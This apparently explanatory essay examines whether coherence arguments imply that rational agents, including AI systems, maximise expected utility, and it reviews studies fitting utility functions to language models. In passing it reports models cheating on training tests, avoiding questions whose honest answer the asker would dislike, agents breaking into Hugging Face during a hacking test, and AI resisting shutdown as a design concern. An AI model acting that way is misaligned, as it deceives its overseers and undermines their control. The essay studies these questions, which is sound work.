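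A trader can't count on her to do this, because she has no preference for making either swap, whereas the woman with circular preferences wanted to make every one. She can avoid the loss by refusing just one of the two swaps.

Some writers on AI have claimed that "coherence theorems" settle the matter by proving that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems these writers cited and found none that proves the claim.

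The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker theorems connect their axioms to a utility function, but they don't show that people who violate the axioms lose anything. Dutch book theorems show that someone with inconsistent probabilities can accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict her beliefs, not her preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

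Thornley accepts that money pumps are relevant, but someone can reject their premises. In the argument for completeness, he rejects the premise that the woman has no rule to protect her. She could follow a rule never to choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she turns down the better-paid music job for law, she then refuses to swap law for the original music job. She can follow this rule without ranking law against music.

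The rule also never makes her act against her preferences. Suppose she has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule would force a choice against her preferences only if it excluded B for being worse than A and left her with C, which she likes even less than B. But C would then be worse than A too, and if she had known that both later options were worse, she would have taken A.

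This proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming and that she can predict her own later choices. If the law firm unexpectedly collapses and only the original music job is left, she will have to take a worse offer than one she turned down. Thornley attributes such losses to a lack of knowledge, not her preferences. This seems right, since someone with complete preferences could have the same bad luck.

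A more serious worry is that the rule could gradually fill the gaps in her preferences. Once she has turned down the better-paid music job for law, she has to act as if law were better than the original music job. After enough offers, she might behave just like someone with a complete ranking. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen calls this effect trammelling. He formalises a choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences, proves that it keeps them away from dominated strategies, and argues that trammelling has limits. In the example, she could still accept or refuse a new music job that matched the better-paid offer, so her preferences would still have a gap.

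A critic replied to Thornley that there are obviously theorems relevant to whether an agent is coherent. This is mostly a dispute about what to call the theorems, because a theorem can be relevant to coherence without proving that agents with incomplete preferences lose out. The critic also thought completeness was a reasonable assumption, and challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent, economically useful system that lacked complete preferences and wasn't obviously badly designed.

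*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) proposes training an AI agent to have preferences between courses of events of the same length, but none between a short course and a long one. Shutting the agent down early shortens its course of events, so an agent with no preference about the length has less reason to resist. Such an agent cannot be represented as maximising the expected value of a single utility function. The experiments used simple agents moving around small grids, so they leave open whether a powerful system could be useful and keep these gaps in its preferences. Even so, a designer might have a good reason to want incomplete preferences.

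Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) gives an argument that doesn't need a trader, about a hospital with a limited budget. Suppose the hospital funds one treatment that costs $2 million per life saved and turns down another that costs $500,000 per life. Moving $2 million from the first treatment to the second would save four lives instead of one. Whatever else the hospital cares about, it is wasting money unless it puts roughly the same price on a life in all its decisions. Yudkowsky presents such arguments as evidence that an agent that doesn't waste what it values will look as if it weighs everything on one scale.

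This is a good argument for consistency among decisions that draw on the same budget, but it doesn't determine the price. Officials with no settled view of what a life is worth could adopt $10 million as a convention and apply it everywhere, just as the woman could pick a career and stick to it. A single utility function would then fit their decisions, although their preferences would be as incomplete as before.

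In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examined the wider argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility. The argument's premises are that an agent must act this way to avoid exploitation, and that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. Bales concluded that the argument fails, but he thought that the way it fails helps us see how to model such systems. Thornley's rule shows one way for an agent to avoid exploitation without meeting the conditions of expected utility theory.

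### May a rational person care about risk itself?

People violate the independence axiom in Allais's problem, and some philosophers think they are entitled to. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argues that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to the worse results of a gamble, even if they agree about the probabilities and the value of each prize.

Expected utility has no place for this difference. Buchak adds a function r, which represents how much a person cares about a given chance of doing better. For a gamble with a worst, a middle and a best outcome, the value is

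u(worst) + r(chance of at least the middle) × [u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(chance of the best) × [u(best) − u(middle)].

The person starts with the value of the worst outcome, since she will get at least that, and adds the value of each possible improvement weighted by r(p), where p is her chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is cautious, because a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of its value.

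Let r(p) = p² and give nothing a utility of 0, 100 million francs a utility of 1 and 500 million a utility of 1.5. Allais's four options then have these values:

- A, 100 million for certain: 1
- B, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 ≈ 0.985
- C, an 11% chance of 100 million: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D, a 10% chance of 500 million: 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015

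This person chooses A and D, the popular pair. Prospect theory can produce the same pair, but Kahneman and Tversky offered it as a description of how people choose, whereas Buchak's claim is about what is rational. Her cautious person doesn't misjudge any probability, but cares about features of the whole gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is, as well as the average of its parts.

A trader can exploit her with a money pump. Suppose she holds B, which is settled in two draws. The first gives her an 89% chance of winning 100 million. If she doesn't win, the second gives her a 10/11 chance of 500 million. Before the first draw, the trader offers to replace the second draw with a certain 100 million, for a fee of one franc. That would turn B into A, which she prefers, so she pays.

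If she doesn't win in the first draw, the trader offers, for another franc, to swap the certain 100 million back for the 10/11 chance of 500 million. The certain prize is worth 1 to her and the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24, so she pays again. She now has what B would have given her, less two francs. If she wins in the first draw, she has the 100 million she would have won anyway, less one franc.

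If she foresees this, she won't pay the first franc, because she knows she would undo the swap. But then she is left with B, although she prefers A and could have had it by keeping to a plan. In the 1990s, the philosopher Edward McClennen defended keeping to such plans, which he called resolute choice. A resolute person pays for A at the start and refuses to swap back.

Defenders of independence object that once the first draw is over, the 89% chance is gone, and it would be irrational to let it affect what she does next. The resolute person answers that she chose A as a whole because it guaranteed that she would end up rich, and that swapping back would give up the guarantee. This repeats the original disagreement about independence, since the axiom requires her to ignore what she might have won in the other branch. The pump makes the cost of violating independence vivid, but it is unlikely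 to persuade someone who rejects the axiom and keeps to her plans.

People's own judgments provide some further evidence. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which of several rules, including independence and transitivity, they wanted their decisions to follow. Participants had an incentive to answer carefully because their picks could determine which lottery they received. They then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the experimenters showed them the conflict and let them reconsider. Most participants wanted to follow the standard axioms, and many revised their choices to fit them.

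This counts against the idea that violations always express what a person wants. Many participants seem to have treated them as mistakes. But some didn't revise their choices, and a person who sees a rule stated in general terms may endorse it without thinking of cases like Allais's. The experiment also can't refute Buchak, because she claims that this kind of caution is permissible, not that everyone has it. Even if many people want to obey a rule, that doesn't show that those who reject it are irrational.

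### Does coherence imply having goals?

Even if a rational agent had to satisfy every axiom, we might learn little about what it would do. Rohin Shah made this point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) about a common argument that advanced AI is dangerous. The argument holds that humans won't be able to find any exploitable incoherence in a machine much smarter than they are, because the machine would find it first. The machine would therefore look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. Such maximisers are supposed to be dangerous because they protect their goals and gather resources to achieve them.

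Shah objected to the last step because, if utility can depend on whole histories, any behaviour maximises some utility function. His examples were a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither seems to be pursuing a goal, and nobody could exploit either, but we can describe both as maximising expected utility. Intelligence wouldn't necessarily give an agent goals. A machine might contain an excellent model of the world and of how to influence it, and still twitch, because nothing connects the model to its actions.

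A utility function over states of the world, such as how many apples someone has, is more restrictive, but Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system would have one.

He used the same point against the claim that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and by mistake assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The only harm from this error is a sore toe. The claim is much more plausible when the error concerns a broad goal, such as whether people's experiences should match reality. The danger therefore comes from having the wrong goal, and the axioms don't imply that an agent has any goal in this sense.

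In a later comment, Shah added that a good argument for the danger of AI should also work in a world without chance, where the machine could predict everything. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, so in that world they would require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. He found it hard to believe that anyone could infer from transitivity alone that a machine would threaten humanity.

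One reviewer thought Shah had argued against a claim Yudkowsky never made. The reviewer read Yudkowsky as claiming only that expected utility is the right way to model an agent if it is pursuing goals. Shah replied that readers had come away with the stronger claim anyway. He thought people were quite likely to build machines with goals, but for reasons to do with people, not because of a theorem.

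### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted that any behaviour is logically consistent with maximising some utility function. But she thought it mattered more which kinds of behaviour become more likely. Coherence could push agents in a particular direction even if it never rules any behaviour out.

Her argument depends on distinguishing how an agent looks from what happens inside it. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy spending time together there. The other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the first is likely to stay where it is, while the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their disagreement.

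An AI assistant could have a similar conflict. In Grace's example, it buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for something no better than the original $5 membership. An observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly these purchases. But if the assistant in fact wants its owner to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change, because it is giving away money it wants its owner to keep.

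Grace expects such changes to make an agent more consistent without giving it a completely different goal. Suppose an agent is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. It is more likely to settle on a fixed price, such as twelve, than to develop a desire for one elaborate sequence of trades. It would also become more effective, because an agent with conflicting preferences wastes effort on starting projects and cancelling them, like a company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different plans.

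She did not claim to know how strong this pressure is. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the pressure on them can't have been overwhelming. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary Grace wrote shortly afterwards, lists conditions for the pressure to change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and to change its preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to matter, and the agent must treat them as a reason to change its preferences rather than conclude that a loss is fine if it results from a series of good trades.

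These conditions allow simpler solutions. A commenter on Grace's post suggested that an agent might adopt a simple fix against a particular money pump, which would reduce the pressure to reorganise everything else. Thornley's rule is one such fix. It blocks the money pump used to argue for completeness but leaves the gaps in the agent's preferences. Many people do something similar when they refuse to deal with pushy salesmen, without working out a consistent price for everything they own.

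In the comments, Shah and Grace found that they mostly agreed. Grace proposed distinguishing between weakly having goals and strongly having them. Coherence might lead an agent from the first to the second. Shah accepted that this argument makes sense, although he didn't know how strong the effect was. He had been disputing the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all.

Richard Ngo, another commenter, thought both sides needed a clearer account of what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. Grace distinguishes preferences from behaviour, but in a footnote she identifies preferences roughly by their tendency to produce certain actions. Ngo compared utility to health points in video games. A character dies when her points reach zero, and someone could prove theorems about why having more is good. Real people also die if they suffer too much damage, but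 a doctor can't design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that if an argument showed that doctors should use something like health points to decide which patients to treat first, it would be a great advance, even if it left damage undefined. Ngo agreed that such a system could help doctors set priorities, and compared this to how economists use utilities. He objected to using the same concept to work out how a mind functions. Coherence arguments can support using utilities to compare options without showing what inside an agent produces its choices.

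### Can training supply the missing premise?

The debate resumed in 2026 in the comments under Shah's post, where one commenter argued that his objection did not account for how AI systems come to have their preferences. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. If the score depends on results, a system that pays to trade an apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for another apple will do worse than one that keeps its apple. Such a system could in principle prefer histories with circular trades, but training would remove that preference.

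The commenter thought the same process explains why animals mostly behave as if they rank what they want. As a recent example, the commenter cited the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their hacking abilities. Agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to manage it.

Another commenter replied that this argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and the second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave in dangerous ways, such as gathering resources. Shah's point was that the second part doesn't work without the first. Grading an agent on outcomes during training is one good reason to believe the first part, but that part is still an extra premise about what the agent cares about and doesn't follow from coherence.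 The commenter strongly expected future powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but no theorem guarantees this, and the commenter considered that gap important for anyone trying to design a safe system.

The reply is right about the logic, and it matters in practice because developers can choose what to grade. They could mark down a system for bypassing a security check even when the program it wrote works. Such training would encourage a preference about how things happen, which is a preference about histories. Training on outcomes also penalises only waste that occurs during training. If a system never meets a trader who exploits its unranked options, training does not penalise it for leaving them unranked.

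The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that AI agents can pursue a goal through many steps. But an agent could do that with incomplete preferences, or with the attitude to risk that Buchak describes, so the break-in is much weaker evidence that AI agents satisfy the axioms.

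## Do language models have utility functions?

Researchers have tested the consistency of AI preferences most thoroughly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict text, and further training turns it into an assistant. Nobody writes a utility function into the model, so if it has one, that function came from training.

### Fitting a function to a model's answers

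In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes.

A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they used a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), then

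P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

Suppose a language model chooses a car over $1,000 in 84% of its answers, and $10,000 over the car in 84%. If we give each outcome a variance of 0.5, the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. We can then fit both results by giving $1,000 a mean of −1, the car 0, and $10,000 a mean of 1. From these numbers, we would predict that the model chooses $10,000 over $1,000 about 98% of the time. We didn't use that pair to find the numbers, so we can use it to test them. If the model chose $1,000 half the time, no means and variances would fit all three results.

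Mazeika and colleagues fitted each model's utilities for all the outcomes at once, then tested them on choices left out of the fitting. The fitted functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, which appeared in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest. Their choices between lotteries also came closer to expected utility. This is good evidence for the as-if reading, at least for answers to questions of this kind.

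They drew a stronger conclusion, that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". As part of their evidence, they trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to predict the fitted utilities from a network's internal activity, and the probes worked better in larger models. As with the neurons that track the value of juice, this doesn't establish the literal reading, because a network that understands the sentences may represent how pleasant each outcome sounds without using that information to choose.

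Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The ranking therefore applies to more than "A" or "B" replies, but the questions were still about imaginary situations.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most striking results concerned trade-offs between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve

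U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants for that country. Suppose that a is 1 for both the United States and Japan, and that b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life. This is roughly the exchange rate they reported for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They inferred that the model had deeply ingrained biases, which it might deny if someone asked about them directly.

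Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the result depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries in pairs, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it gave that answer for every pair.

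This makes it hard to treat the exchange rates as the model's real values, but it doesn't show that the model values all lives equally. Developers train models to avoid biased statements, so GPT-4o may have learned to pick a neutral answer whenever one is available. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates. On the fitted curves, even five American lives count for less than one Japanese life, which is a larger gap than we would expect if the model were only breaking ties. A single utility function can't describe both the forced choices and the neutral ratings, though both are real patterns in the model's answers.

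### Changing the question

Khan and colleagues found that smaller changes also affected models' answers. They gave five models survey questions and reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of average human answers across countries. In another experiment, models rated job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural traits.

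Mazeika and colleagues had reported much more stable results. The utilities they fitted to GPT-4o hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, put pages of computer code before them, added typing errors or relabelled the options. The findings are compatible because the two teams measured different things. A list that runs from kayaks to asteroid impacts contains many easy comparisons, so its overall ranking can stay stable while answers to subtler questions shift.

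Mazeika and colleagues also presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, because models often favour one position. When the choice was between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever was listed first. It always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret a constant "A" as a sign of indifference, and found that counting it as a 50–50 preference made the fitted utility functions more accurate.

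But the model might have no ranking of $3,000 against the car, like the woman who couldn't rank music against law. A small raise, to $3,100 for example, could show which is true, but the steps to $1,000 and $10,000 are too large to tell.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that models' economic preferences changed with the way the options were presented when the models had to answer with a single token, a word or piece of a word. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using tests of economic choice to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function. The economic theory behind these tests assumes one agent with an explicit budget, and a prompt is only loosely like a budget.

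### From answers to actions

Models asked to choose between outcomes such as receiving a kayak don't get what they choose, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models showed several consistent preferences. For example, they were more likely to choose the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear.

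More capable models again had fewer circular preferences. When the task was to answer questions from the website Quora, the correlation between capability and the frequency of circles was −0.67. Models' tendency to pick an option because of its position explains some of this. If a model always picks the first option and the order is random, its choices amount to coin flips. Three coin flips have eight possible outcomes, two of which form a circle, so the model will appear to have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples.

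Wang and colleagues count this as incoherence, whereas Mazeika and colleagues would count it as indifference. Without the most strongly position-biased models, the correlation for Quora questions weakened to −0.60. For tasks from real occupations, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Choices with consequences therefore give some support to the as-if reading, but the link with capability is less certain than the first figure suggests.

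Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it ranks highly. They fitted utilities to seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They told it that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes near the top of the model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Other models judged pairs of entries without being told which outcome was attached to each entry.

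Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time against entries written without one, so the models were capable of better work. Consequences did have some effect. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no named cause.

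A utility function therefore described these models' choices between outcomes very well but didn't predict how well the models did their work. This is strong evidence against the view that the fitted ranking is a goal behind everything a model does. It's weaker evidence that the ranking has no influence, since a conscientious human translator who prefers some charities to others might also do equally good work for all of them. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found a similar result earlier in 2026. Models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks.

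*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict how the models would play the final round of several games, which required no planning ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would take for itself. Errors about the partner's payoff and the effect on the environment varied with the game and the model.

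### Inferring costs from medical decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe medical experiments in which a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They separately asked the model how likely the illness was, then looked for the utilities that best explained its decisions.

Suppose a model can't defer, and that a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed illness a loss of 4. If the probability of illness is p, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p and ruling it out has an expected loss of 4p. A model that minimises expected loss will diagnose the illness when p is above 20%. An observer who sees such a model switch at 20% can infer that it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm.

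The inferred costs matched between 61% and 82% of decisions, depending on the model. The costs that the models reported matched only 24% to 60%. The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, and a function that assigns deferral a low cost can easily match those decisions. Even so, the models' reported costs were a poor guide to their decisions.

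Yamin and colleagues then included the model's own earlier probability estimate in the prompt. The inferred costs now matched 85% to 100% of decisions, but the costs had changed, and the models deferred less. Writing the probability down doesn't make a missed illness any worse, so if the costs measured how bad the outcomes were, they should have stayed the same. The as-if reading works well within each version of the prompt, but a literal utility function over medical outcomes would have to fit both versions with the same costs. Yamin and colleagues claim only to describe the models' behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it.

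### Do errors become more systematic on long tasks?

If a model had a stable goal that differed from its developers' goal, we would expect its failures to lean in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same question at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's squared error that is due to variance its "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its answers average 10, so all of the error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

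They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Qwen family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was due to variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, but the pattern also held between short and long attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Within the Qwen family, larger models' errors on easy questions were more systematic. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy.

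These results count against the idea that models fail on long tasks mainly because they are steadily pursuing some other goal, but they don't show that the models lack goals. A student who badly wants to pass an exam will also make more erratic mistakes on the hardest questions. The measure covers only errors, and the larger Qwen models made fewer of them overall. So a model could come closer to maximising a function as it grows, even if its remaining errors become more random.

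### Is the training reward the model's goal?

Developers do use explicit scores, called rewards, in reinforcement learning. The rewards often come from a second program, a reward model, that learns to predict which outputs people would choose. But what earned reward in training is not necessarily the trained model's utility function. Mazeika and colleagues, despite their claims about emergent values, warn against confusing the two.

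Alex Turner made the case for separating them in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The distinction is easiest to see in a simple training rule called REINFORCE:

change in parameters = α × reward × gradient of log P(action).

Here α sets the size of the step, and the gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely. Suppose a model runs a test on its code with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a number stored in the network. If z is 0, the probability is 50% and the gradient is 0.5. The model runs the test and gets a reward of 1. With α at 0.4, the rule adds 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2 to z, which raises the probability to about 55%. This process doesn't require the network to represent the reward or aim at it.

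Several goals can also earn the same reward. A model that gets rewarded when its code passes tests might come to aim at working code, at passing tests or at the reward itself. As long as the tests are good and the model can't tamper with them, all three goals lead to the same behaviour. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. In his example, such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

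In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his claim to methods like REINFORCE, in which the agent learns how to act but doesn't use a model of the world to plan. An agent that plans by calculating the reward of each possible action does aim at reward. Critics argue that today's language models also optimise reward, because they sometimes cheat on tests in training. Cheating shows that a model has learned something other than the intended task, but a model that aimed at passing tests would cheat in the same way as one that aimed at reward. To tell them apart, we would need cases where passing the tests and getting the reward require different actions.

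Part of the dispute is about what "target" means. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes a state that an agent acts to bring about from a measure that guides its learning. Reward is a target of training in the second sense, because the training process searches for behaviour that scores well. This doesn't settle whether the trained model acts to bring about reward. A model can keep acting after its training ends, with no reward to learn from, whereas people keep learning while they act.

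The preferences that Wang and colleagues found are some evidence that a model's choices don't simply reflect what it was rewarded for. Developers often reward models for tedious work, yet the models avoided it when they could, and no obvious reward explains why they also avoided tasks from real estate. But Wang and colleagues couldn't test the same models before their assistant training, so they couldn't trace where these preferences came from.

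## What goes wrong when the model is treated as the goal itself?

Turner warned against assuming that a model's training reward is its goal. People make a related mistake when they write a function to summarise what they want and then pursue the function itself. Any such function leaves things out for convenience. A formula for choosing a holiday might cover price and weather but not the friend who can't afford to come. The omission does no harm if the person choosing remembers her friend, but it becomes a problem if she follows the formula as though anything missing from it did not matter.

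### Betting the world at 51%

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a large donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who wants the largest possible total of happiness (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*). He also said he felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing.

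Bankman-Fried raised two caveats. A second Earth might not double the value if humans would have settled that planet anyway, and nobody could know the offer was genuine. He then took "the pure hypothetical". He never plainly agreed to play repeatedly, but he defended doing so. When Cowen suggested that the game would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

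If one Earth counts as 1 and nothing as 0, each bet multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After twenty bets, the expected value is 1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51²⁰, or about 1.4 in a million. The expected value is high only because there are over a million Earths in that rare case. Maximizing expected value also means never stopping, since one more bet always adds 2%. Someone who never stops will lose everything with probability 1, after about two bets on average.

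Expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to take the bet. Suppose a person gives a utility of 0 to no Earths, 0.5 to one and 0.75 to two. The bet is then worth 0.51 × 0.75 ≈ 0.38, less than the 0.5 she gets by not playing, so she refuses. Bankman-Fried's answer also assumes that utility rises in a straight line with the number of Earths, so that losing the only Earth is exactly as bad as gaining a second one is good. This assumption leaves out any value a person places on humanity's survival in addition to the amount of happiness. On Buchak's view, a cautious person could accept the straight line and still refuse. If she weights the probability of winning by r(p) = p², the bet is worth 0.51² × 2 ≈ 0.52, compared with 1 for not playing.

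*Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (Confino, 2024) reports that a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers. His answer about imaginary Earths, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), doesn't show that his attitude to risk caused the fraud or the collapse. A person can accept Cowen's game without stealing, and many people who steal have no view on expected value. Bankman-Fried also didn't calculate everything. In the same interview, he explained that he avoided all meat because judging whether each animal had lived a good life took too much effort.

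### Small stakes

Risk neutrality is more reasonable for a donor who provides a small share of a cause's funding. Suppose a cause has $1 billion and does good in proportion to the square root of its funding, so each extra dollar does a little less than the last. A donor can give it $1 million for certain or take a 51% chance of giving $2 million. With funding in millions, the certain gift adds √1001 − √1000 ≈ 0.0158, and the gamble adds 0.51 × (√1002 − √1000) ≈ 0.0161 on average. The gamble is slightly better because the square-root curve is almost straight over such a small change in funding. But if the cause bet its whole $1 billion at the same odds, the expected good it does would fall from 31.6 to 22.8.

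Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)*, gives this reasoning as his "knee-jerk response". The reasoning assumes that donors' luck is independent. If they all own shares and the market crashes, the cause loses much of its funding at once, and the curve matters again. *Against much financial risk tolerance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, links the argument for small donors to risks specific to one investment, such as a start-up. Tomasik (2013) recommends rough risk neutrality when giving to large charities that can easily expand, but risk aversion when giving to small new ones, where the first dollars matter most and donors learn from funding several projects.

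None of this supports Cowen's game, in which the player stakes everything there is.

### Maximising a proxy

A function can also mislead when there is no risk. Suppose a school divides ten hours a week between maths (x) and music (y), and the true value of the timetable is √x + √y. An even split gives √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. But the school can measure only its maths results, so it maximises √x as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it values. It therefore gives all ten hours to maths, which yields a true value of √10 ≈ 3.16.

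| Hours of maths | Hours of music | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If a school starts with one hour of maths, following the proxy raises the true value until maths reaches five hours. After that the true value falls, slowly at first. Cutting the last six minutes of music raises the proxy by less than 0.02 and lowers the true value by 0.30.

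*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. She gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. If the robot's work settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

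Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Setting each to 5 gives a total of 20. If the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, it will push those to about 7.07 each. If the other two can fall to zero, the total is about 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated this proxy, true utility rose for a while before it fell. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also ended in a loss.

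They also give a condition under which the harm has no limit. The robot will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, if the feasible states at or above that level do not extend to infinity in any direction and an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition misses what makes ordinary proxies harmful. Suppose we value happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit us to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone brings us to about (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25. That leaves us worse off if we started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but better off if we started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It also excludes every utility function that has a lower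 limit, although a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every best possible state, at least one feature that the proxy ignores is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best state.
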